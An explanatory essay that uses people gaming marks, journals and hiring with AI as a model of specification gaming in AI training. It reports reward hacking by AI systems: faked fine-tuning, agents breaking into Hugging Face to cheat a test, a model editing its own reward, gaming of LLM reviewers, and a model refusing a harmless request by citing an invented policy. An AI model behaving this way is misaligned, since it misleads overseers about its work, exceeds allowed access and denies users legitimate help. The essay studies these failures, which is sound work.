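# People who use AI to game evaluations as a model of specification gaming

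## Goals, proxies and gaming: the basic ideas

Specification gaming is behaviour by an AI system that satisfies the objective its designers wrote down but not the one they had in mind. Many researchers call it reward hacking. People do something similar when they raise a mark, a ranking or an interview score without improving what it is meant to measure, and chatbots have made this easier in coursework, publishing and hiring. Schools, journals and employers have defences against it, some of them very old. Whether those defences would also work in AI training depends on how similar the human and machine behaviour are.

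A teacher wants a student to learn how to build an argument but can't observe that directly, so the teacher marks her essay instead. The student pastes the essay question into a chatbot, tidies up the answer and hands it in. She gets a good mark, but it mostly reflects the chatbot's work, and she has learned very little.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives a machine example. Two of the company's researchers, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that the points would reflect the informal aim of finishing the race. Instead, the program learned to circle in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went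 the wrong way round the track, the program scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

Four terms apply to both people and programs. The *goal* is what the evaluator wants, such as a student who can argue or a boat that finishes the race. The *proxy* is the measurable stand-in that earns the reward, such as the student's mark or the boat's points. *Gaming* means raising the proxy in a way that does not serve the goal. *Optimisation pressure* is the amount of search, effort or training that goes into raising the proxy. A student who spends an evening with a chatbot applies a little of this pressure, while a training run can involve millions of attempts to raise a score.

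Gaming need not be dishonest, and the same act can be gaming under one goal and good work under another. If the course exists to teach students to work with chatbots, the student's essay may be what the teacher wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) make the same point about machines in *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI company DeepMind. In one of their examples, designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. For someone testing only the learning algorithm, this is a success, because the algorithm found a new way to earn the reward. The researchers place the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled human experts and proved pivotal in the game, and concede that no objective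 test separates the two ends.

The same article introduces the subject with a student who copies a classmate's homework to get the answers right and does not learn the material. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) begins similarly, with teachers who teach to the test and scientists who publish many weak papers to advance their careers. Both works already compare people with models, but only as an illustration, and neither tests how far the comparison holds.

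### How training rewards a loophole

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. The model makes an attempt, such as a run through the game or an answer to a question, and some procedure gives it a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. This process repeats many thousands of times. The algorithm doesn't take into account how the model earned the score. If the boat drifts into the lagoon by chance and hits three targets there, it becomes slightly more likely to do so again, and after enough rounds it does little else. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, considers it almost a tautology that successful cheating during training makes later cheating more likely.

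Gaming a proxy does not require an intention to cheat. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes from AI research, describes a 2021 competition in the dungeon game NetHack. A player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. Programs manage this so rarely that a reward for winning alone would give them nothing to learn from, so developers usually train them on the game's running score. Many of the high-scoring programs stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. They had no information that anyone disapproved of this. Institutions use proxies for much the same reason that developers train on the score. A university cannot wait to see how its graduates fare over a whole career before it gives them marks.

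For language models, the reward usually comes from tests, human ratings, reward models or LLM judges, and each has its own weakness. A test might run the model's code or compare its final answer with the right one. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) notes that checking the final answer doesn't show whether the reasoning was complete and sound, which developers also care about. Human raters can judge things that no test captures, but only from what they see. In one experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, people watched clips of a simulated robot hand and judged which came closest to grasping an object. In training, the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The researchers eliminated this particular behavior by adding visual cues for depth.

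Human ratings are also slow and expensive, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. A reward model may learn to reward features that merely accompany good answers, such as length or a certain style. An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the work directly. It reads everything in the answer, including any claim that the answer deserves a high score.

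A reward and its surroundings have to fit each other. Krakovna and colleagues class the boat as a case of badly designed *reward shaping*, the practice of giving small rewards on the way to the final outcome. But, as Dharna and colleagues argue, the same points on a track without a lagoon would probably not have produced endless circles. Similarly, the marking scheme for a coursework essay may not have changed in twenty years, but it was a tolerable proxy only as long as writing a decent essay took some of the skill that the teacher wanted to develop.

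### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of the general problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary targets to control inflation, and each country tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that an observed regularity of this sort "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia lists his conference paper as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law.

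In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart calls his remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He adds that authorities that have set a target want to be able to show that they met it, and may ignore manipulation when they notice it. Most retellings omit this point. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the auditing of British universities (*‘Improving ratings’*, 1997).

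Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, arrived at a similar law at about the same time, but his deals more directly with corruption. He argued that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt that number, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. They defended themselves by saying that the agreed goal had been to improve scores on that test, a clear case of mistaking the proxy for the goal.

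Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The simplest requires no gaming. Suppose the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise. Selecting the candidates with the highest M favors both high G and lucky noise, so the winners' G is on average lower than their M. If G and the noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, candidates who score ten points above the average on M are, on average, only about five points above it on G. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *regressional* Goodhart, and it occurs with any imperfect measure.

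In the *extremal* variant, selection reaches cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the *causal* variant, the evaluator's own intervention breaks the link, as when a teacher drills general test-taking skills and two tests that used to agree stop agreeing. In the *adversarial* variant, another party with different aims exploits the evaluator's choice of measure. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law here, and the student with the chatbot also belongs here. The boat is harder to place, but it is closer to the extremal variant because the program had no aim apart from the score its developers gave it, and an assumption about how points and finishing go together failed.

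That difference in mechanism does not stop the outcomes from looking alike. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) draws from the earlier literature the common finding that the gap between proxy and true quality widens with optimisation pressure, and that it belongs to the proxy and not to the intent of whoever is optimising. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, writes the gap as

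Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y),

where x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, r* is what the developers really want and r̃ is the proxy reward. Early in training the two tend to rise together. Reward hacking, on the survey's definition, sets in when further training systematically shifts the model towards answers that raise r̃ and lower r*. This is stricter than gaming as defined above, which asks only that the goal should gain nothing. A student who would have learned nothing from the essay anyway games the mark without making anything worse.

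### Two things called reward hacking

The term "reward hacking" now covers two phenomena that do not always occur together. An online essay, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, calls them *misspecified-reward exploitation* and *task gaming*. Misspecified-reward exploitation happens during training, when the model earns a high reward through behaviour that the developers would rather not have rewarded. The boat and the Lego arm are examples, as is a chatbot that learned to flatter because raters liked flattery. Diagnosing it requires knowing which reward the model was trained on.

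Task gaming is cheating on a task that someone has given the model in words, typically after training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked models to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what it does. After several failed attempts, OpenAI's o1-preview made the script copy an existing model and add random noise to it, to simulate the effect of fine-tuning. The recent cases that have drawn the most attention are also task gaming. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test.

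There is some evidence that exploiting rewards in training leads to cheating elsewhere. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 per cent of cases, while R1-Zero, a related model trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent. This comparison covers only one model family. Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded progressively worse forms of gaming, beginning with flattery, and then gave it access to the code that computed its own reward. The model altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, whereas a model without that training never did so in 100,000.

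But each can occur without the other. Training can produce flattery even when the model has no assigned task to cheat on. Conversely, *Confusion around the term reward hacking* cites experiments in which models learned to game tasks even though every training label was correct, or after training on documents that only discuss reward hacking. The remedies therefore differ. Repairing the reward removes the incentive that made the boat go in circles, but it may have no effect on a model that fakes results because it has a general disposition to appear successful.

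From here on, *specification gaming* means the exploitation of a faulty reward during training, unless the sentence says that a finished model is cheating on a task. This choice matters for the comparison with people, because the obvious human example, the student, fits the other sense better. She knows what her teacher wants, sees that the mark does not depend on it, and decides to game the assignment. The boat program had no description of a finished race that it could disregard. A closer human counterpart to training might be a researcher whose work drifts towards what reviewers like over ten years of acceptances and rejections, without his ever deciding to game anything. An honesty pledge would do little to change his behaviour, since he could sign it sincerely.

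The distinction would blur for a model that could work out how its training rewards it and cared about that reward for its own sake. Such a model would be gaming its training much as the student games her course. The essay's author knew of no such model, but later evidence raises some doubt about whether one exists. Rogero reports an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's model o3 increasingly put satisfying the grader ahead of following human instructions as training went on.

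Whether a defence against cheating carries over from people to models depends on how it works. Keeping phones out of an exam hall works on any student there, because it removes the means of cheating. The threat of a penalty works largely through expectation, so it can deter a student who is never penalised. In ordinary RL, a penalty changes the model only when it is applied to an attempt the model has actually made, so a threat that is never carried out has no effect unless the model can reason about its own training and acts on what it concludes. For each institutional defence that might be adapted to a training objective, the practical question is which facts about people make it work and whether they also hold for a model in training.

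## How people use AI to game publishing, exams and job applications

Two cases of gaming can look alike and still need different defences, because the evaluators look at different things or the gamers want different things. Describing every case in the same way makes such differences easier to spot. The procedure used here has six steps:

1. Name the goal.
2. Name the proxy.
3. Name the evaluator, and say what she actually looks at.
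4. Name the gamer, and say what he stands to gain.
5. Say what AI made cheaper.
6. Say what observation would show the proxy parting from the goal.

For the student with the chatbot, the goal is skill in argument, the proxy is the essay mark, and the evaluator is a teacher who sees only the finished text. AI made drafting faster, so the student gets a good mark and a free evening. If she then did much worse on a short argument written in class without help, the teacher would know that the essay mark no longer reflected her skill.

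The last step, choosing the observation, takes the most thought. Scores can rise because people are doing better work or because they are gaming, so the observation has to be of something the gamer had no chance, or no reason, to improve. There must also be a possible result that would not indicate gaming. If a student argues as well in class as in the essay, the teacher has no evidence of gaming, however much of the essay came from a chatbot.

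### When using AI is not gaming

Using AI is not gaming if the work has the qualities the score is meant to measure. If a chemist with sound results asks a chatbot to turn her notes into fluent English, the journal that accepts her paper still gets the research it wanted.

Cases like hers are the main reason to judge papers by their quality, however the authors wrote them. In *More Versus Better*, an editorial for the management journal Organization Science, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) call bans on AI unrealistic and bad for research, but decline to say how much AI use is appropriate. They used AI themselves to write code for their figures, outline sections and find better phrasing, then revised the text heavily by hand. Claudine Gartenberg told an interviewer that she uses AI coding tools "all day long" (Cohen, *AI is flooding peer review*). The journal's decisions also suggest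 that a little AI does no harm, since its editors asked for revisions at least as often when papers were lightly AI-assisted as when they had almost no AI text. Under a strict ban, the journal could have lost 101 papers that its editors thought worth developing.

Journals can judge papers by quality only if reviewers have time to read them. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a proposal for using language models as first reviewers, argues that the volume of AI-driven submissions is straining review capacity and making journals' decisions less accurate. At Organization Science, about one in 8 papers with little or no AI text earned an invitation to revise, compared with one in 32 of those that AI had mostly written. To keep up with submissions, the journal went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to about 60, all of them volunteers. Some deputy editors now handle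 more than 250 manuscripts a year.

Both sides can accept that a paper's quality doesn't depend on who typed it, but they disagree about whether anyone still has time to judge that quality. How a paper was written matters only because checking it takes so much work. Editors use shortcuts such as fluent prose to decide which papers deserve a careful reading, and fluent prose becomes a less reliable sign of quality whether the chemist or a charlatan uses the chatbot. The complaint about volume is therefore sound, but it doesn't justify treating AI text as proof of gaming, which would punish the chemist and spare anyone who writes weak papers by hand. In WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026), the editor-in-chief of Organization Science argues that academics should redesign the evaluation of research from scratch instead of adjusting peer review to AI. Caps on submissions,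 discussed later, are a more modest response.

### Publishing

Universities want good research, but they often rely on journals to identify it, and their hiring and promotion committees count publications. Researchers game this system by publishing papers that add little to knowledge. Since late 2022, language models have made such papers much easier to write.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for the effects in 2.1 million preprints, which are papers shared online, usually before peer review. The preprints were posted on the servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024. To detect AI use, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. They counted a later abstract as AI-assisted if its wording was close enough to that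 of the rewritten versions, and counted its author as an adopter from then on. They then compared adopters' output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who had not adopted AI.

Output rose by 36.2 per cent on arXiv, 52.9 per cent on bioRxiv and 59.8 per cent on SSRN. The researchers also used names and institutions to guess who was writing in a second language. The gain ranged from 23.7 per cent for authors on arXiv with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3 per cent for authors on bioRxiv with Asian names at institutions in Asia. One would expect this pattern if AI helps most where writing used to be hardest. None of it is evidence of gaming, because the figures would also include people like the chemist.

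The findings on quality are more worrying. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of prose with a standard formula, Flesch Reading Ease:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A low score means long sentences and words, which the researchers treated as complex writing. They measured quality by whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the preprint by June 2024. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The researchers found the same reversal in 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, using reviewers' scores to measure quality. An editor who had learned to treat complex prose as a sign of care would now often be wrong.

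Authors who post many papers give the detector more chances to flag one, so a productive period could be a cause of apparent adoption as well as a result of it. The detector also misses people who edit AI text thoroughly, and they may be the ones who use it best. Publication is also an unreliable measure of quality here, because acceptance is what gamers are after. If reviewers had accepted polished but empty papers, the study would have counted those papers as good. The ICLR scores have the same weakness. Evidence up to mid-2024 suggests that such papers mostly did not fool reviewers, but the models of that time wrote much worse than today's.

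Organization Science offers a view from inside one journal, including the papers it turned down. Gartenberg and colleagues examined all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026, using the detection program Pangram to estimate how much of each abstract AI had written. Submissions were 42 per cent higher in the 23 months from January 2024 than in the 23 months from January 2022, and AI-assisted papers account for nearly all of the rise. The editors probably did not know which papers these were, but they treated them very differently:

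| AI score of the abstract | Submissions since ChatGPT | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

AI did not necessarily make the papers in the lower rows worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author with more and less AI text, the link between AI and editors' decisions was no longer statistically significant. Perhaps too few authors had submitted papers of both kinds to give a clear answer. Or authors who use AI heavily may be ones whose papers would have been rejected anyway, in which case AI has mainly made it easier to submit a weak paper.

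The journal's editors were slightly less likely to reject papers that were easy to read, but in the human-written preprints that Kusumegi and colleagues studied, complex prose had been a good sign. Complex prose may therefore never have been a reliable proxy for every evaluator.

The editorial uses a ranking of business schools to test whether pressure to publish explains the extra submissions. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking schools by their publications in a list of leading journals, now 24 titles long. Some schools then published much more in those journals. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 of these schools with 48 that had a similar earlier record but had responded less to the ranking. After ChatGPT's release, monthly submissions per school rose by about 0.10 more at the responsive schools than at the others, or one extra paper every ten months. The difference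 came entirely from papers with an AI score of at least 15 per cent.

This fits the idea that people who were already pursuing a proxy now use AI to pursue it faster. However, more than half of the difference came from papers scoring 15–30 per cent, which did as well with editors as the human-written ones. Papers scoring above 70 per cent contributed little, and their contribution was not statistically significant once the researchers left out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong. The evidence that incentives produced more AI-assisted papers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they produced bad ones.

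Public health datasets allow a more mechanical way of producing papers. Large surveys such as the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey record hundreds of facts about thousands of people, and anyone can download the results. An author can pick one exposure and one illness, test whether they go together, write up the result in a standard format, and repeat with another pair. A language model can write both the analysis code and the text. If an author tests 200 pairs that have no real connection, about ten will look like discoveries at the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The author can then publish ten papers that never mention the other 190 tests. A reviewer who sees only one of the papers may find nothing wrong with it. To expose the problem, someone would have to check for the same associations in a second dataset or correct for every pair the author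 tried. Following a formula isn't gaming in itself, since a standard analysis of a well-chosen pair can be useful.

Some people skip the research and writing and buy a place in the author list of a finished paper from a business known as a paper mill. The proxy is the name in the list, which should mean that the person contributed to the work. Abalkina, Kunešová and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Pandora's box*, collected more than 4,000 offers from over 200 social media channels, then searched for the advertised titles in conference proceedings of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). They found 1,720 papers in 286 proceedings, and at one conference these made up 23.51 per cent of the total. The papers list more than 6,500 researchers in 55 countries as authors. Six-author papers predominate, which matches an advert in *BuyTheBy* (2026), a dataset of paper-mill advertisements,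 that offers six places per title and publication within 90 days. Retraction Watch's *Buying a first author slot* reports that a first authorship costs between $56 and $5,600, and that patents, textbook authorships and national awards are also for sale.

All this is evidence of a market but not of AI use, because a match between a title and an advert doesn't show who or what wrote the paper, and the trade is older than ChatGPT. *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021) lists 434 papers that may have come from one Russia-based mill, all identified by March 2022. AI has probably made manuscripts cheaper for the mills too, and a fall in advertised prices after 2022 would be some evidence of that. Buyers seem to run little risk. Journalists at Nature matched adverts to 53 published papers, and publishers had retracted only five of them,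 according to Research Information's *Paper mills expose global market for authorship fraud, Nature analysis finds*.

### Homework and exams

Schools have an advantage over journals because teachers can test pupils without AI. This makes the sixth step of the procedure fairly easy. The goal is learning, the proxy is a homework or practice score, and the test shows whether higher scores still reflect more learning.

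Researchers ran a randomised trial at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another also had ChatGPT, and a third had a version of ChatGPT modified to give hints and withhold answers. The Hechinger Report writes that the pupils with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than the textbook group but scored 17 per cent worse on a later test. Those with the hint-giving version solved 127 per cent more and did about as well on the test as the textbook group.

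Practice scores were misleading in both AI groups. With ordinary ChatGPT, practice scores (the proxy) rose and learning (the goal) fell, as in the stricter definition of reward hacking given earlier. With hints, practice scores rose even further and learning stayed the same. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have ranked the textbook group last, although no group beat it on the test. This happened without any cheating, since the researchers had given the pupils the chatbot.

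In a much larger study, pupils chose whether to use AI. PPC Land reports that David Stromberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu tracked 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months. AI use raised homework scores by 18 per cent and cut assignment time by roughly a third, but closed-book exam scores fell by 20 per cent. According to TechBriefly (2026), the fall in monthly exam scores came within six months, and scores on high-stakes entrance exams fell by 18 to 24 per cent over two years.

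About 80 per cent of the lost learning came from pupils who finished their assignments unusually quickly. This is stronger evidence of gaming than the exam results are, because copying an answer is faster than asking for an explanation and working through it. But the study did not assign pupils at random, so those who were losing interest in school may have copied more and also learned less for other reasons. The Turkish trial avoids that problem and found a loss of similar size, although it covered only four sessions.

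Other experiments found no harm, or even a benefit. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it in supervised sessions, some with AI and some without. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on unaided tests, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile, and the gain was still there a week later. UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn't. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* describes two sections of an economics course, one of which used AI in a structured way. Exam scores did not differ, but the AI section had only 29 students, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

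How pupils use a chatbot seems to matter more than whether they have one. The two versions of ChatGPT in the Turkish trial led to different test results, and in China the harm was mostly among pupils who rushed. A school that wants to measure gaming would learn more from comparing homework with unaided work than from asking who uses AI.

If candidates can use AI in the exam itself, the examiner loses some or all of that comparison. *Students' Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams* reports an experiment in a graduate course on time series analysis, in which two cohorts each had AI for one of two midterms. Access to AI was associated with higher scores only when students had prepared adequately, so the marks still reflected some of their own knowledge. This was only one course, and a model that could answer every question correctly on its own would remove the remaining gap in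 scores between prepared and unprepared students. That possibility is one argument for returning to supervised exams.

### Job applications

On Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short-term work, an employer can receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, as Anaïs Galdin explains in Dartmouth Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. Employers need a quick way to tell which of these strangers can do the job, and a letter written specifically for it used to help.

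The economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling explains why. Suppose a tailored letter is worth $5 to an applicant because it improves their prospects. If writing it takes $3 worth of an able worker's time and $8 worth of a less able worker's, only the able worker will write one. The employer can then use the letter to pick out able workers, even if its content is useless. If a chatbot writes the letter for ten cents, both workers will send one, and the employer can no longer tell them apart.

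Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested whether this had happened. Their data cover about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com and 2.7 million applications, from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model grade more than 1.6 million of the applications on nine questions, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Five questions concerned tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the details of the job post. The other four concerned general qualities such as clear English. The total was

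s = (18/28) × (2 × tailoring points + general points),

which runs from 0 to 18. An application almost identical to another by the same worker got no tailoring points. As a measure of effort, Galdin and Silbert took the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

In that earlier period, a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as a $26 cut in the asking price, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250. Workers who spent more time got higher scores and were also more likely to finish the job successfully. In applications from late March 2024 onwards, the same difference in score improved a worker's chances only as much as a price cut of about $15. Among letters from the platform's own AI tool, those that workers spent more time on got lower scores, and a high score no longer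 predicted that the worker would complete the job.

*Making Talk Cheap* uses a simulation to estimate what would follow if letters, which had lost a good part of their value by 2024, lost all of it. Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the market before ChatGPT and then removed the letters, leaving employers with only prices and workers' profiles. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. The total benefit to workers and employers fell by just 1 per cent, so the main change was in who got the jobs.

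*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same marketplace, Freelancer.com, before and after it introduced an AI writing tool in April 2023. Workers on certain paid plans got a button that generates a cover letter from the job description, and employers could not see who had used it. Using the button raised tailoring, measured by keyword overlap, by 1.31 standard deviations, and workers who had previously written the least tailored letters gained the most. Across the market, the correlation between tailoring and employer callbacks fell by 52 per cent. It also fell for letters written without the button, so workers who still tailored their own letters benefited less from doing so.

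Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which summarise past work on the platform and are harder to fake. The correlation between these scores and callbacks rose by 22 per cent. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs in the five months after the launch. Employers may have adapted well, or the effects may take longer to appear. Reputation is an imperfect substitute because newcomers have none, and Galdin and Silbert estimate that workers' visible characteristics, including reputation, explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability.

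Research on other kinds of hiring suggests smaller effects. Columbia Business School describes experiments in which generative AI made evaluators 4 to 9 per cent worse at distinguishing skilled candidates from less qualified ones. The fall of 52 per cent is not directly comparable, because it concerns a single feature of the letter and not the employer's overall judgement. In *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that matter little to recruiters.

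A worker who uses AI to write a tailored cover letter is gaming the application if she lacks the ability that such a letter used to indicate, but not if she has it and only wants to save time. Both workers' letters may be equally good, and the employer finds out the difference only when the work is due. Tailoring is somewhat like the length and style that a reward model may learn to reward. It used to accompany quality without being part of it, and it became a much less useful signal once anyone could produce it with almost no effort.

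### The cases compared

| Case | Goal | Proxy | Evaluator | Gamer | What AI made cheaper | Observation that would show the proxy parting from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished papers | Sound research | Acceptance, with elaborate prose as a shortcut | Editors and reviewers | Author with weak results | Fluent, complex writing | More complex papers get worse reviews |
| Extra journal submissions | Research that advances the field | Number of papers in listed journals | Editors, then promotion committees | Researcher whose school counts papers | Drafting a whole manuscript | The extra papers do worse with editors who don't know how the authors wrote them |
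| Formulaic dataset papers | Reliable findings about health | A published, statistically significant link | Reviewer who sees one paper at a time | Author who tries many pairs and reports a few | Analysis code and standard text | The links fail to appear in a second dataset |
| Bought authorship | A real contribution to research | A name on a paper | Committees that count papers | Buyer of the place | Possibly the mill's manuscripts | The title matches an earlier advert |
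| Homework | Learning | Homework score | Teacher who sees the finished work | Pupil who copies answers | Answers | Scores without AI fall while homework scores rise |
| Exams with access to AI | Competence in the subject | Exam mark | Examiner | Candidate who could not answer alone | Answers during the exam | The same candidate does much worse under supervision |
| Job applications | Ability to do the job | A tailored letter | Employer with many applications | Less able applicant | Tailoring | Tailoring no longer predicts completed work |

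## When a language model does the grading

In most of the cases so far, a person graded work that a machine had helped to produce, but language models now do some of the grading too. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) cites a detector's estimate that AI generated 21 per cent of the reviews at ICLR 2026. The organisers of ICML, another machine-learning conference, found that some reviewers had used language models after agreeing not to. AI can therefore grade an author's work without the author knowing.

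The two kinds of gaming are most alike when a language model does the grading. An author and a model in training both submit text to a language model, and both gain if it gives a high score for the wrong reasons. An author who asks a chatbot to review her draft, revises it and asks again is running a small version of the training loop by hand. We could learn little about the boat race from the essay, because a teacher and a points counter have different weaknesses. But when both graders are language models, a weakness that researchers find in one setting may well exist in the other.

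### Rewriting papers for AI reviewers

Baumann and colleagues picked 60 ICLR 2026 papers at random and had language models review them. They then gave each paper and its review to another model, which rewrote the paper's text without new experiments or human supervision, for about $0.25 a paper. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale across 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. One of the four prompts asked for an outright attack on the reviewer, but scores rose under the others too.

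A rewrite can earn a higher score without gaming the evaluation, but these rewrites mainly added hedges such as "may" and emphatic words such as "robust". The more substantial changes mostly added interpretations that the experiments did not support. The small gain in score had little to do with better science.

The AI reviewers also agreed with each other much more than with human reviewers. AI scores had a correlation of 0.49 with other AI scores and 0.15 with human scores, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The AI reviewers gave higher scores too, with averages of 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for humans.

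The AI reviewers may agree because they all recognise merits that people miss. Baumann and colleagues used real reviews of 8,015 ICLR papers, each with at least one human and one AI review, to compare how well human and AI scores predicted the conference's decisions. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Human scores reached 0.822 and AI scores 0.710.

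The comparison probably favors the human reviewers slightly. ICLR papers had about four reviews each, and most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, which makes the human average less noisy. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality, so the evidence that AI scores are worse than human scores at predicting the committee's decision is stronger than the evidence that they are worse at identifying good research.

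In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) separated presentation from substance more strictly. Their system used an AI reviewer's comments to revise more than 500 recent preprints, each for up to eight rounds. It could reword and reframe the papers, but could not change data, figures, equations or numerical results. Scores out of ten rose by 1.21 points on average, and 75.1 per cent of papers gained at least one point.

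Repeated revision seems to raise scores a great deal. On a subset of papers, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, a single rewrite of the kind that Baumann and colleagues tested added 0.33 points. An agent that kept revising in response to reviews, without trying to game them, added 0.90, and the full system added 1.53. An honest author who keeps revising until the chatbot gives a good review could therefore end up with an inflated score.

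The AI reviewers often accepted revisions that only appeared to fix a weakness. One paper reported tests on only two datasets, which the first review criticized as too few. The revised paper described the same two datasets as complementary, and the next review listed them as a strength. The score rose from 3 to 6, and three of the six original criticisms disappeared, although none of the results had changed.

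Drawing attention to strengths worked more reliably than answering criticism, which became harsher in 31.6 per cent of rounds. Scores for papers that lacked important experiments levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5. Framing may also influence human reviewers, and it may have less effect on newer models than on the ones in these studies.

Defenders of AI review can also argue that human reviewers are erratic. Experiments at the NeurIPS conference found that about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from other reviewers. Baumann and colleagues reply that human errors are scattered, so they partly cancel out, and a trick that works on one person may not work on the next. But a rewrite that fools one AI reviewer often fools the others. I think this is the stronger part of their argument, because it would still hold if AI reviewers became more accurate than people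 on average.

### Training against a judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the optimisation pressure comes from training. They had one large model, gpt-oss-120b, mark answers from 0 to 9, and treated its scores as correct. They trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of these examples. Some judges gave a score straight away, while others, called reasoning judges, first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned from the large model's own. The researchers then used the judges' scores as the reward for training three small language models, for up to 1,200 steps, and had gpt-oss-120b mark the trained models' answers to about 1,000 new prompts.

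With the judges that scored straight away, the proxy diverged from the goal, as expected. Most of the trained models eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell, and using a larger judge only delayed this.

One model trained against a reasoning judge learned to get high marks without doing the tasks. Models trained this way got higher and higher marks from gpt-oss-120b as well, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggested that reasoning judges had solved the problem. The researchers then read about a hundred of the one model's answers. When a prompt asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to become successful, the model refused, cited an invented policy against exactly that request, and added a note approving of its own refusal. It did much the same in all the other answers they read.

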